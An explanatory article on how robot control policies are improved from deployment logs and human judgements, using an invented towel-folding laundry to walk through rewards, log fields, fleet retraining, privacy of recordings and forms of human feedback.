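# How robots learn from deployment logs and human judgements

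## The loop of acting, recording, judging and retraining

Learning from deployment means improving a robot's control software with records of the robot's ordinary work. For each job, the robot records camera images, joint positions, motor commands and the result. People can judge the results, and engineers can then retrain the software on the records and judgements together. The approach draws on imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce what a person did, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In the older alternative, engineers write the robot's behaviour as rules and edit them when something goes wrong.

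### One failed fold

In an invented example, a laundry has 20 robots that fold towels. Each robot makes 50 attempts a day. An attempt, which researchers also call an episode or a rollout, is one try at the task from start to end. Of the day's 1,000 attempts, 850 succeed. An attempt involves about 200 decisions, each covering half a second of movement, so it takes about 100 seconds.

Cloth is hard for robots to handle because, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFolDeX*, a benchmark for folding on real robots, it keeps changing shape, hides parts of itself and responds differently after every contact. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on real-time robot control, divides towel folding into four stages: grasp both sides, fold forward, grasp both sides again, and fold back. In one of the laundry's 150 failures, the left gripper closes on its corner in the first stage, but the right gripper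 closes four centimetres inside the other corner. The robot doesn't drop the towel or collide with anything, but the forward fold pulls the towel askew, the second grasp takes hold of the crooked edge, and the attempt ends with a strip of cloth sticking out. The robot adds the towel to the stack and starts on the next because its software doesn't check for crooked towels.

The log, the stored record of attempts, now contains the images, the movements and the software version. In the afternoon an employee watches the clip and marks it as failed. That single verdict covers all 200 decisions, though perhaps two of them caused the failure. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the robot maker AGIBOT's account of training on its own fleet, describes the same difficulty in tea-making, where a failure near the end may result from a poor grasp several minutes earlier.

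Overnight, a training run compares this attempt with the other 999. In some of those, the gripper also closed too far in but then reopened and gripped again, and most of those folds came out straight. The folds that continued with the bad grasp mostly came out crooked. Training therefore adjusts the software, without anyone writing a rule about four centimetres, so that the robot is more likely to reopen the gripper and less likely to carry on when the images look like this. All 20 robots load the new version the next morning.

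The failed fold alone could not have produced this change, because a failure is evidence against an action but does not show what to do instead. The better action has to come from elsewhere in the log, either from another robot's success or from an intervention, in which a person takes control during an autonomous attempt and corrects it.

### Terms and notation

The policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word as a synonym for "feedback controller", the engineers' term. In learning from deployment, the policy is usually a neural network. At step *t* it receives an observation *oₜ* and outputs an action *aₜ*, and π(*a*|*o*) is the probability it assigns to action *a* given observation *o*. In the laundry, retraining might raise π(reopen the gripper | this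 image) from 0.1 to 0.4.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. It controls two arms using three cameras, one mounted between the arms and one on each wrist, and outputs joint positions and gripper commands in short chunks, at 50 commands per second. Half a second of folding would then be 25 commands, which count here as one decision. The notation treats the observation as if it contained everything relevant about the situation, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, since something relevant, such as a corner tucked under a towel, may not appear in any image.

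A reward is a number *r* that scores behaviour and that training is meant to increase. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. The sum of rewards over a fold of 200 decisions, *R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₂₀₀, is then 1 or 0, and its average in the laundry is 0.85. Amin and colleagues instead subtract 1 for every step and a large amount for failure, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one.

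The value function *V*(*o*) is a prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Under the 1-or-0 scheme, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, it is simply the chance that the attempt will still succeed. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted:

*A*(*oₜ*, *aₜ*) = *rₜ* + *V*(*oₜ₊₁*) − *V*(*oₜ*)

Suppose the chance of success is 0.88 just before the first grasp and 0.45 just after it. No reward has arrived yet, so the grasp's advantage is the change in that chance, −0.43. If reopening the gripper and gripping again raises the chance to 0.80, that correction has an advantage of +0.35. One verdict at the end of a fold can thus become separate scores for individual decisions. Amin and colleagues apply the same idea over several steps at a time.

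The behaviour policy is whatever produced the logged actions. In a working fleet, it is a mixture of older policy versions and people who took over the controls. A value function fitted directly to the logged outcomes predicts what happens if that mixture keeps acting. The 0.45 above is the chance of success for robots that handle a bad grasp the way the robots in the log did, and a policy that handles it better would have a higher chance.

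### Rules, demonstrations and outcomes

An engineer could try to prevent the crooked fold with a rule that makes the robot open its grippers and start again if they are less than 40 centimetres apart after the first grasp. Anyone can read such a rule and work out what the robot will do before it moves. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a paper on automated driving, hand-written planners are easy to interpret and naturally enforce safety constraints, but their logic generalises poorly to complex or unfamiliar scenes. Schoellig and colleagues write that known structure in a controller lets engineers analyse mathematically whether the system will remain stable and within its limits.

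The towel rule fails when a smaller towel arrives, so the engineer writes an exception, and handling cloth keeps requiring new ones. In *ClothDojo*, a simulator for garment handling, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) say that flattening and folding involve regrasping in mid-air, swinging the cloth open, switching hands, turning the garment round and tidying up after a fold. When to do each, and with which arm, depends on the shape the previous action left the cloth in, which a fixed script cannot easily provide for. Huang and colleagues also describe many mixed systems for garments, in which a learned network selects the grasp points and a pre-written controller carries out the movement. Engineers can also keep fixed limits on speed and force around a policy that is otherwise entirely learned.

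Copying demonstrations removes the need to foresee each case. In a demonstration, a person controls the robot to show how the task is done. Training then raises the probability that the policy gives to the person's action in each recorded situation. Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, write this aim as maximizing the average of log π(*a*|*o*) over the data. Copying needs no reward, and the network can respond sensibly to towels that are intermediate between those in the demonstrations. But errors build on one another. A slightly wrong grasp leaves the towel in a shape that no demonstrator produced, which makes the next action less reliable, and a fold takes 200 actions. Another limit, which Amin and colleagues note, is that a policy trained only to copy can at best perform as well as the demonstrations.

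A policy updated from outcomes learns from the robots' own attempts, including how to handle towels in shapes that only robots get them into. The update can still copy actions, but only from successful attempts. In the laundry, this discards 150 attempts and their 30,000 decisions. Many of those decisions were good, including several at the start of the attempt that ended in a crooked fold. Value-based methods keep all these decisions and use predictions of reward to separate the good from the bad. RECAP, the method of Amin and colleagues, does this with the advantage. Wang and colleagues instead train a network to predict how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation, and they shift the policy towards actions with higher predictions.

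Engineers cannot read such a policy. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantees for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the physics. In driving, according to *TrafficSignBench*, a learned planner's rule violations become harder to detect when conditions differ from those in training. These are reasons to divide the work between written rules and a learned policy. "Never exceed this force near a person" belongs in a rule because it is short, checkable and dangerous to get wrong, while the learned policy should handle problems such as how to rescue a half-grasped towel.

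### Why people judge the results

Learning from outcomes requires a person or a program to judge which outcomes were good. Some of this judging is easy to automate. In the simpler laundry task of Amin and colleagues, the robot has 200 seconds, and a timer can check whether it meets that limit. It is harder to check automatically whether the laundry is well folded. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, attributes the difficulty to having to express several, often competing, aims in a single number, the reward. It describes writing rewards by hand as slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error.

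A formula that scores a folded towel only by how little table it covers would also reward a towel crumpled into a ball. Adding flatness excludes the ball, but an unfolded towel is flatter still, so the formula needs weights to balance the two. Huang and colleagues' fold score combines reduced area, flatness, how rectangular the top surface is, how much the layers overlap and how close the cloth lies to the table. They did not compare the result with one correct template, because a garment can be folded well in several ways. To set the weights, they used end states reached by human experts and successful corrections by people as good examples, and unfinished robot attempts as bad ones, so the score still reflects people's idea of a good fold. The score also relies on a simulator, where the position of every point of the cloth is available, whereas cameras above a real table show mostly the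 top layer.

Written marking schemes help, though they tend to leave some judgement to the marker. The *FASTER* scheme gives half a point for a towel that is folded but "not well aligned", and the marker has to decide how well aligned is good enough. Liu and colleagues have at least two evaluators grade the neatness of each finished garment from 0 to 5, and they record a grade only when the evaluators agree.

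*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) describes the usual reward formula for robots that move among people, which subtracts reward whenever the robot comes closer to someone than a preset comfortable minimum. But *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), a study of cleaning robots at an airport, cites earlier research that found no single distance is right everywhere, because it varies with the situation, the culture and the person. In a narrow passage, people may accept a robot close by on one side but dislike it on the other, and in a dense crowd, a robot that cannot keep its distance may freeze. Bystanders can say at once whether a robot came too close, but they usually can't give a formula for it.

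*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to score robot behaviour, compares human verdicts with written criteria. A human verdict can apply to any task and comes closest to capturing the task's purpose, but it takes effort and can be subjective or inconsistent. A written criterion is repeatable and takes little effort to apply, but it is valid only where it represents the task properly. Human judging takes considerable effort even in the small invented laundry, where a day's attempts amount to about 28 hours of video.

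### Retraining overnight or during the work

The laundry retrains in batches. As Dong and colleagues define this arrangement, the policy stays frozen while the robots work, and between rounds engineers retrain it on all the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues also retrain in batches, which they say is for convenience. Wang and colleagues object that a cycle of collecting, training and deploying is slow to take in new experience. In their continuous version, the robots send attempts to a central learner as they work. The learner trains on a mixture of old and new data and sends out an updated policy at intervals. If a laundry's supplier changed the towels at nine in the morning, the robots could have a partly adapted policy by noon.

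Training during the work requires judgements to arrive as fast as the attempts, so an employee who reviews clips in the afternoon is too late. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that also trains during the work, in which each attempt goes to the learner once an operator has labelled it. Robots may also run different versions of the policy at the same time, which makes it harder to say how good the policy is. If the laundry's learner issued 20 versions in a day, each would have about 50 attempts behind it. Chance alone typically shifts a success rate of 85% by about five percentage points in a sample of 50, and by about one point in a sample of 1,000. A small decline that is visible after a day with one frozen policy would therefore be indistinguishable from chance. For a fleet whose conditions change slowly, the overnight batch looks like the better choice.

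### Two dangers

Human judgements can be wrong in a consistent direction, an error known as feedback bias. Suppose the laundry's employees judge folds from the overhead camera, and 60 of the 850 "successes" are rumpled underneath. Occasional misclicks would largely cancel out over many labels, because some favour the robot and others count against it, but the hidden rumples always count in its favour. Training then makes the robot more likely to repeat the motions that produced them, and if rumpled folds are easier to make, their share grows. The recorded success rate rises while customers receive worse towels, and more labels from the same camera would strengthen the error.

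The records can also fail to cover situations that the new policy will face. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and Schoellig and colleagues name it as a key challenge for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored attempts without acting during training. The work itself can change, as when a laundry that has only folded hand towels starts taking heavy bath sheets. Retraining can also cause the shift. Suppose the new policy begins to favour flicking the towel open from the middle, which no robot or person in the log ever tried. The value function still estimates how well the flick will turn out, though no recorded attempts support the estimate. Because training favours actions with high estimates, it tends to select those that the value function overestimates. The next day's log will contain the flicks and their outcomes, so the loop can correct this kind of mistake,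 provided that it is acceptable for a real robot to make it first.

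## What to record each day and what the records are worth

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the minimum log for copying a demonstration: the robot's own state, the camera images, and the actions that followed. The overnight comparison of 1,000 folds needs a fuller log, because several policy versions and people may have produced the attempts, and some attempts went badly.

### The fields of a usable log

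The table takes the crooked fold from the invented laundry as its example.

| Field | Entry for the crooked fold | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Images and joint positions, timed by one clock | Three images and both arms' joint angles, 30 times a second | Training pairs an image with a movement from another moment |
| Action the robot executed | Right gripper closes four centimetres inside the corner | Training credits or blames an action that never happened |
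| Robot and policy version | Robot 7, version 41 | Nobody can tell whether the last update helped |
| Who had control at each moment | The policy throughout | A person's rescue counts as the policy's success |
| Start and end of each intervention | None | Training copies the mistake along with the correction |
| Outcome label and who gave it | Failed, employee B | Training has no reward, and nobody can trace a careless marker |
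| Probability the policy gave to the action | 0.6 | Engineers lose one way of estimating a new policy's score from old attempts |

Timing errors are easy to overlook. Cameras, joint sensors and motors report at different rates, and West writes in *The data layer tax for robot learning* that most teams build their own data tools because existing ones handle such mixed streams badly. (West's company, Rerun, offers an alternative.) If a gripper moves at 20 centimetres per second and the image timestamps are a fifth of a second late, the log misplaces the gripper by four centimetres, as much as the error that spoiled the fold.

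A crash can also mismatch images and actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a fleet of 96 two-armed robots controlled by a policy on remote servers. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, the action for the last image before the crash may arrive after the restart. The robot would then act on an outdated image, and the log would pair the action with the wrong image without any error message. To prevent this, the system tags every request with the robot's station, an ID for the current run of the program, and the attempt and step numbers. The restarted program discards any reply to a request sent before the crash.

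The executed action can differ from the one the policy requested. If a fixed speed limit cuts a requested 30 centimetres per second to 20 and the log keeps only the 30, training will treat the result of moving at 20 as the result of moving at 30.

Records of who had control help engineers calculate the policy's success rate and choose training data. If people rescued 40 of the laundry's 850 successful folds, the policy's own success rate is 81%, not 85%. The 96-robot system marks every frame as the policy's or a person's. To train the starting policy, its engineers used only stretches of about a second in which a person supplied every action. They also skipped the first moments after each takeover, when people may hesitate or move the controls abruptly.

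The probability of the chosen action is the hardest field to fill. A policy that picks from a short list of actions computes a probability for each, and the log can store it. Many vision-language-action models instead start from random numbers and reshape them, in several steps, into a chunk of movement. The probability of that chunk has no formula that is quick to compute. During training, *Learning from Fleet Experience* substitutes a measure of how well the network predicts the direction from random noise to the recorded action. This is enough for copying actions, but some tests of a new policy require the probability itself. A team that may want to run those tests can at least store the exact policy version and the random numbers, so that it can approximate the probability later.

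### Missing failures and interrupted attempts

Storing only successes saves space and removes bad examples, but it also removes the failures needed to calculate how often each action works. Suppose the laundry's robots make 120 bad first grasps in a day. In 50 cases the robot reopens the gripper and tries again, and 40 of those folds succeed. In the other 70 it carries on, and 14 succeed. From the full log, an engineer can calculate that reopening works 80% of the time and carrying on 20%. With only the successes, the engineer sees 40 folds where the robot reopened the gripper and 14 where it carried on. A robot trained to copy those folds would still favour reopening, but the engineer couldn't tell that carrying on usually fails.

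Storing only successful attempts is worse for methods that learn a value function. If the reward is 1 for success and every stored attempt succeeded, the best prediction is *V*(*o*) = 1 in every situation, including after a bad grasp. The advantage of every action before the end of the attempt is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the training signal disappears.

Published collections of robot data have often left failures out. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, argues that these curated collections don't show a policy how to recover after an arm slips or drops something. O'Shei welcomes a plan by the RoboColosseum project to publish every attempt from 10,000 hours of tests on more than 100 robots. As with the crooked fold, the recovery has to come from elsewhere, but failure logs show where one is missing. People can then demonstrate it, or engineers can look for it in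 other attempts. For example, the 96-robot system uses the seconds before a failure to find similar moments in successful attempts.

Crashes remove data less visibly. In that system, an unfinished attempt is stored only at the robot site, and a fault deletes it. This keeps fragments out of training and loses little if faults are random, but some faults depend on what the robot was doing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* lists a triggered joint limit among the typical causes, along with network interruptions and low batteries. If 30 of the laundry's 150 failures ended with an arm at its joint limit and were missing from the log, the recorded success rate would rise from 85% to 88% (850 out of 970), and the policy would never learn to avoid that position. It seems safer to keep a short record of every interrupted attempt, with the cause and the last few seconds of data, even if training leaves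 it out.

### Moving logs to training and policies back

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier fleet of 23 mobile robots at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots. The robots moved misplaced rubbish into the right bins at 30 waste stations in three office buildings. Learning from scratch on real robots would have taken too long, so the team began with practice in simulation and a hand-written grasping script that succeeded about 20% of the time. Twenty robots then practised in rooms the team called classrooms, partly on scenes the fleet had encountered in the offices. Each week the team sent the robots its latest policy, and over 24 months the robots gathered 9,527 hours of experience.

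The final system sorted 84% of misplaced objects in difficult test scenes and reduced wrongly sorted waste in the offices by up to 53%. Its reward shows why a log must cover the whole attempt. The robot received a reward of 1 for putting a misplaced object into the correct bin, but a picture of the object in that bin doesn't show whether the robot had taken it from the same bin.

*SOP* (2026), short for Scalable Online Post-training, shortens the cycle from a week to minutes or less. Each robot records its current attempt locally. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the recording to shared storage and posts a notice to a message queue, which the central learner checks for new data. A failed upload leaves no partial data behind, and the queue keeps notices through network failures. The learner publishes a new policy every 25 training steps. It sends only the parts of the model that training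 changes, about 780 megabytes, which typically reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. Robots switch to the new policy only between attempts.

The 96-robot system runs the policy on its servers and sends only actions to the robots, so a new version doesn't have to be downloaded to each robot, but every robot needs the connection while it works. A typical attempt at packing a phone into its box takes up 1.58 gigabytes, nearly all of it uncompressed images. The fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, producing roughly 5 gigabits of data per second, a sixth of what its dedicated link can carry. The laundry's 1,000 folds a day would take up about 1.35 terabytes if stored the same way at 30 frames per second.

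In about seven working hours, the fleet completed 9,834 attempts and had 30 faults on 22 robots. Most faults began with a computer or network problem. A few affected several robots at once, so *Learning from Fleet Experience* counts 19 separate events, or one every 22 minutes on average. Faults took only 8.3 of 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, because the system restarts the affected robot's program and lets the others continue. When the team replayed the day's records under a rule that stopped every robot for ten minutes after each fault, the fleet completed only 74% as many attempts. The figure fell to 33% under a rule that made each policy update wait for an attempt from every robot, mainly because robots work and pause for different lengths of time.

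At the same fault rate, the laundry would have one or two faults a day, which staff could handle by hand. Its nightly retraining doesn't need updates within seconds. But the laundry should label its data as carefully as the larger systems do, including which robot made each attempt. Individual robots in the 96-robot run contributed between 45 and 222 attempts, so if the log didn't identify them, the quirks of a robot that made many attempts could be mistaken for features of the task.

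### Recording people at home and at work

Cameras that film towels also film anyone standing nearby. At Google, office workers who weren't part of the project used the waste stations every day, and a camera pointed at a bin records what people throw away. An employer can ask staff to agree to recording, but staff may find it hard to refuse, and visitors may never see the consent form. In a home, the robot's owner can't consent for a guest.

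Live viewing needs its own agreement from the household. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, an essay on robot businesses, notes that Weave Robotics and 1X can operate their home robots remotely when the robots cannot do a task, which requires the operator to see the room. A household that has agreed to "data collection" may expect the company to store files without realizing that a stranger could also watch their home live.

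Recordings can also leak after a household has agreed to them. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that contract workers in Venezuela had shared images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner in private social-media groups. One image showed a woman on a toilet. The workers had received the images to label objects in them for the robot's training data. iRobot said the testers had agreed in writing to be recorded. By agreeing to help train a robot, they had exposed themselves to a chain of contractors. Any system that relies on human judgements of video needs people to watch it.

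Deciding how long to keep recordings is harder. Recordings of old attempts help engineers test later policies and trace labelling mistakes, but storing them longer leaves more time for a leak. Deleting a family's video also doesn't undo its influence on a policy already trained on it. Privacy is easier to protect at the laundry than in a home. The laundry could crop each image to the folding table before upload, restrict who can watch the clips, and delete routine video after a few months while keeping the joint data and labels.

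### The dispute over deployment data

All this takes staff, storage and network capacity, and some researchers doubt that robots learn enough from ordinary work to justify it. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, first imitating a very large collection of examples and then using reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder argues that web text worked well for imitation because almost every new page contained something new. Robotics has no comparable stock of data, so laboratories collect demonstrations and then have people correct the policy's mistakes. Vedder considers repeating those corrections for every new task untenable, and proposes recreating real situations in a conventional simulator, training the policy there by trial and error, and returning it to the real robot.

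Simulation avoids several difficulties of practice on real robots. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a post by a company that builds simulated environments, says that each new task can take substantial manual work on physical hardware, where failures are slow to identify and costly to recover from. Even USC RASC's *From Generalists to Specialists*, which argues for reinforcement learning on real robots, acknowledges two of the difficulties. A simulator can calculate rewards from inside information that isn't available in the real world, and somebody has to reset a real scene after each attempt, which a simulator does automatically.

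The essay on deployment data raises a different objection, that working robots rarely meet anything new. Customers need success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, and the easiest way to reach them is to restrict the task until little can vary. The robot then repeats a narrow set of situations out of an enormous range. The essay counts 24 independent quantities, such as positions and angles, for a mobile robot with two arms and one object. Ten values for each give 10²⁴ combinations. Useful failures also become rarer as the robot improves. The laundry has 150 failures a day at its present 85% success rate, but would have ten at 99% and one at 99.9%. The essay cites a nut-fitting task at Xiaomi that took about four months to go from 90.2% to 98%. It makes an exception for homes, where tasks vary constantly.

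People who run robots outdoors and in greenhouses report problems that no simulation predicted. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), which draws on eight years of deployment data from the robot company Burro, gives sensor interference and changing greenhouse conditions as examples. Engineers can add such conditions to a simulator only after someone has discovered them. Nikita Rudin of Flexion Robotics, a supporter of simulation, describes using real-world data to adjust a simulator's settings and make training more realistic in TWIML AI's interview *Intelligent Robots in 2026*. Logs can therefore be valuable even to a team that does nearly all its training in simulation.

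*SOP* gives the most direct measurement of the value of new experience, in a shop task of restocking and tidying shelves and coolers. A policy trained on half of the demonstrations succeeded in about 57% of trials. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised that to 61%. Three hours of practice, with the policy's own attempts and human corrections, raised it to 80%. The three hours are clock time, so with four robots working in parallel the total would be 12 robot-hours, still far less than 80. Demonstrations also take more resources than their length suggests, because each needs a robot and an operator and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of them end up being useful for training.

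*SOP* is not conclusive evidence for ordinary deployment, because its robots practised with people ready to intervene, which a paying customer may not provide, and started with a policy that failed often enough to generate plenty of lessons. The 96-robot system is better evidence at high success rates, because it raised phone packing from 79% to 98% success without further human corrections. A fleet of that size, making 9,834 attempts in a day at 98% success, would still produce about 200 failures, whereas the laundry would produce 20. Larger fleets should eventually ease the shortage, according to the essay on deployment data.

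These results concern robots that became better at tasks they already practised. They provide little evidence about whether a million towel folds would help a robot load a dishwasher, and the sceptics' argument about novelty looks strong there. The laundry only needs better folds, so its logs are worth collecting now. As failures become rare, another thousand routine successes will add little, so the laundry could keep a small sample of them while storing every failure and intervention in full.

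## How to collect human judgements

Besides marking a fold as successful or failed, the laundry's employee could score it against a checklist, compare it with another fold, or take over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. Each kind of judgement gives the learner different information and takes a different amount of work. The table applies seven kinds of judgement to the crooked fold from the invented example.

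| Form | Judgement of the crooked fold | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Failed | Tasks with a clear end, such as putting an object in a bin |
| Rubric score | 2 out of 4: flat and on time, but corners apart and a strip showing | Tasks where people can name the parts of good work |
| Rating | 2 out of 5 | Tasks where people recognise good work but can't easily itemise it |
| Pairwise comparison | Worse than attempt 412 | Tasks where attempts differ slightly in quality or manner |
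| Reward sketch | Curve rises until the first grasp, then stays low | Tasks with steady, visible progress |
| Intervention | Operator reopens the right gripper at second 12 | Tasks where mistakes are costly and a person can control the robot |
| Body signal | Brain activity suggests that an observer noticed an error at second 12 | Tasks where the observer can't stop to answer (still experimental) |

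### Labels, scores and ratings

An outcome label is the quickest judgement to give and the easiest to explain to a new employee, but it gives only one verdict for the whole attempt. *CalVLA* (2026) describes training vision-language-action models on outcome labels so that their confidence better reflects their chance of success. Average task success fell in the simulated tests. This may be because the labels didn't show which action caused a failure, so training disturbed useful actions too, but the experiments don't isolate that cause.

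A rubric score is the sum of points given for criteria written in advance. The laundry might give one point each for matching corners, no strip sticking out, a flat surface and finishing within two minutes. The crooked fold would earn two points and a towel crumpled on the floor would earn none, a difference that an outcome label doesn't record. The log should keep the points for each criterion, because a crooked fold and a rumpled one can have the same total. Someone has to write and test the criteria, and scoring each fold takes longer. An extra 15 seconds per fold would add more than four hours for 1,000 folds.

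A rating is a single overall grade. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue that ratings give a learner more information than comparisons do. Choosing between two attempts gives one bit of information and can't show that both were bad, whereas two low grades can.

Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to grade clips from one or both of two simulated robot tasks, with 100 clips per task. The participants found the work easy, rating their workload about 2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12, and some used a grade only once. A "3" from one employee may therefore mean something different from a colleague's "3". The researchers trained separate reward models for each participant, which avoids mixing the scales but requires enough ratings from every person.

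### Comparisons and reward sketches

In a pairwise comparison, a person watches two attempts and chooses the better one. They don't have to decide what a "3" means on a rating scale, and a reward model can turn many of these choices into scores. But each answer requires watching two clips and doesn't show how much better the chosen attempt was.

Comparisons can capture how a robot moves as well as what it achieves. In the user study from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between clips with the arrow keys. The screen showed each clip's score under the task's true reward, as a tiebreaker for difficult pairs. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower score, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

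An overall preference is hard to give when one attempt is faster and the other is safer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name criteria in their own words, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each. In one task, folding a pair of shorts, speed and alignment both mattered. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method performed 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success rewards or overall preferences. The whole gain can't be attributed to better questions, because the policy also learned to use the separate scores as inputs. But the laundry could easily copy the questions by asking which towel is straighter and which robot was quicker, and decide later how much each answer should count.

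In reward sketching, a person moves through a video while drawing a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot is to its goal at each moment. A band at the top of the range marks success. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute, and a typical attempt had 200 frames.

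People agreed well about which moments of an attempt were better than others, but they drew their curves on different scales. The reward model was therefore trained on the order of moments within an attempt and on which moments counted as success, not on the exact heights of the curves. For each of three tasks, people drew curves for 585 to 1,201 attempts, or 1.6% to 3.2% of those in the relevant store, and the model scored the rest. The resulting policy for lifting a cloth succeeded in 74% of 50 trials.

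Early reward models sometimes gave high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted. People then sketched rewards for some of those attempts and retrained the model, typically for two or three rounds. Cabi and colleagues say that the method suits tasks where people can reliably compare two moments. They exclude walking, because it repeats, and tasks where varying the speed matters. Towel folding looks mostly suitable, but people could mistake reopening a gripper for a step backwards even when it saves the fold.

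### Judgements given while the robot works

An intervention shows when a person thought the robot was going wrong and what the person did instead. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats each correction as a comparison in which the person prefers one robot behaviour to another. It also describes earlier research in which robots learn from the absence of interventions. The absence of an intervention is weaker evidence, because an operator who does nothing may approve of the robot's behaviour or may be looking at another robot.

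Interventions also hide what would have happened without them. If the operator reopens the gripper at second 12, nobody finds out whether the robot would have done so at second 13. The main drawback is the attention they require. An operator who watched the laundry's robots one at a time would need about 28 hours to get through a day's folds. That may be worthwhile for a robot that handles glass or works beside a patient, but the laundry can wait until the afternoon to review a crooked towel.

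Signals from the body could in principle provide judgements without people having to answer deliberately. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, including a characteristic response when someone notices an error. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a network to estimate the probability of that response. They used one minus the probability as part of the reward for a simulated arm that had to move a can past obstacles.

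For most of the 12 people recorded, the network was right 70% to 90% of the time. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when it learned from the brain signals, 54% when it learned from a detailed hand-written reward, and none when it was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions. The recordings came from an earlier experiment with a real robot, so nobody wearing electrodes watched the simulated arm learn. The result shows that an unreliable signal can still help, but the method wasn't tested through a shift in a laundry, where employees would also have to wear the electrodes.

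The timing of a question matters too. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), covers 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from people's feedback. Most of the studies that measured feedback behaviour counted how many responses people gave. Only one measured whether people felt safe. The team then ran an experiment to test whether more feedback was also better feedback.

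Forty-four participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted coloured objects from crates at a simulated workstation. One robot carried the crates while two others moved in the background. Participants answered a pop-up question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. Each session lasted at most 15 minutes, and afterwards participants completed a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

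Prompted participants gave an average of 9.2 responses, against 5.2 for voluntary feedback, and a larger share were positive (93% against 78%). Neither mental workload nor the time per response clearly differed. But voluntary feedback matched the questionnaire's safety scores better. The difference was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Voluntary feedback also apparently contained more negative responses, about 1.2 per person against 0.6, based on multiplying the averages.

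Coroiu and colleagues give two reasons to treat the answers with caution. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. Its wording may also have discouraged complaints. The robots stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always technically "sufficient", even when it felt too small. A prompt that appeared at a random moment and asked "Did you feel comfortable?" might have avoided both problems.

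The experiment is still a good argument for letting people complain at the moment something bothers them. But voluntary complaints can't measure how often a robot does well, since people may stay silent for many reasons. The laundry could give its staff a button to flag a bad fold and separately ask for verdicts on a random sample of clips.

### Labelling 1,000 folds a day

Labelling the day's 1,000 attempts at 30 seconds each takes about 8.3 hours, a full day's work for one employee. Each video lasts 100 seconds, so to label it in 30, the employee has to speed it up or watch mainly the end.

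Labelling 200 randomly chosen attempts would take 1 hour and 40 minutes and save about 6 hours and 40 minutes. Chance would typically shift the measured success rate by about 2.5 percentage points, so the estimate would be accurate enough to detect a large decline. But the sample would contain only about 30 of the 150 failures, and the other 120 or so would be logged unlabelled.

A mixed sample would find more failures. Suppose an automatic check of the final image flags 250 folds as doubtful, including 130 of the failures. The employee labels all 250 and a random 100 of the remaining 750. This takes 2.9 hours, 5.4 fewer than labelling every fold. The random 100 should contain two or three failures that the check missed, and each of the 100 counts as 7.5 folds when the laundry calculates its success rate. Without this random sample, nobody would discover which faults the check misses.

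A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, might do the checking. *FailBench* (2026) tested such models on recorded robot attempts and found them reliable when the failure is clear from which object moved, but close to guessing when success depends on whether two things touched. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model scored above 0.60 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. Networks trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. A model could probably spot a towel on the floor, but the laundry shouldn't rely on it to tell whether a gripper has caught one layer of cloth or two.

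### Which attempts to compare

Comparisons need stricter selection, because 1,000 folds make 499,500 possible pairs. Choosing pairs at random wastes many answers. If one towel is neatly folded and the other is on the floor, the reward model learns almost nothing new from the answer.

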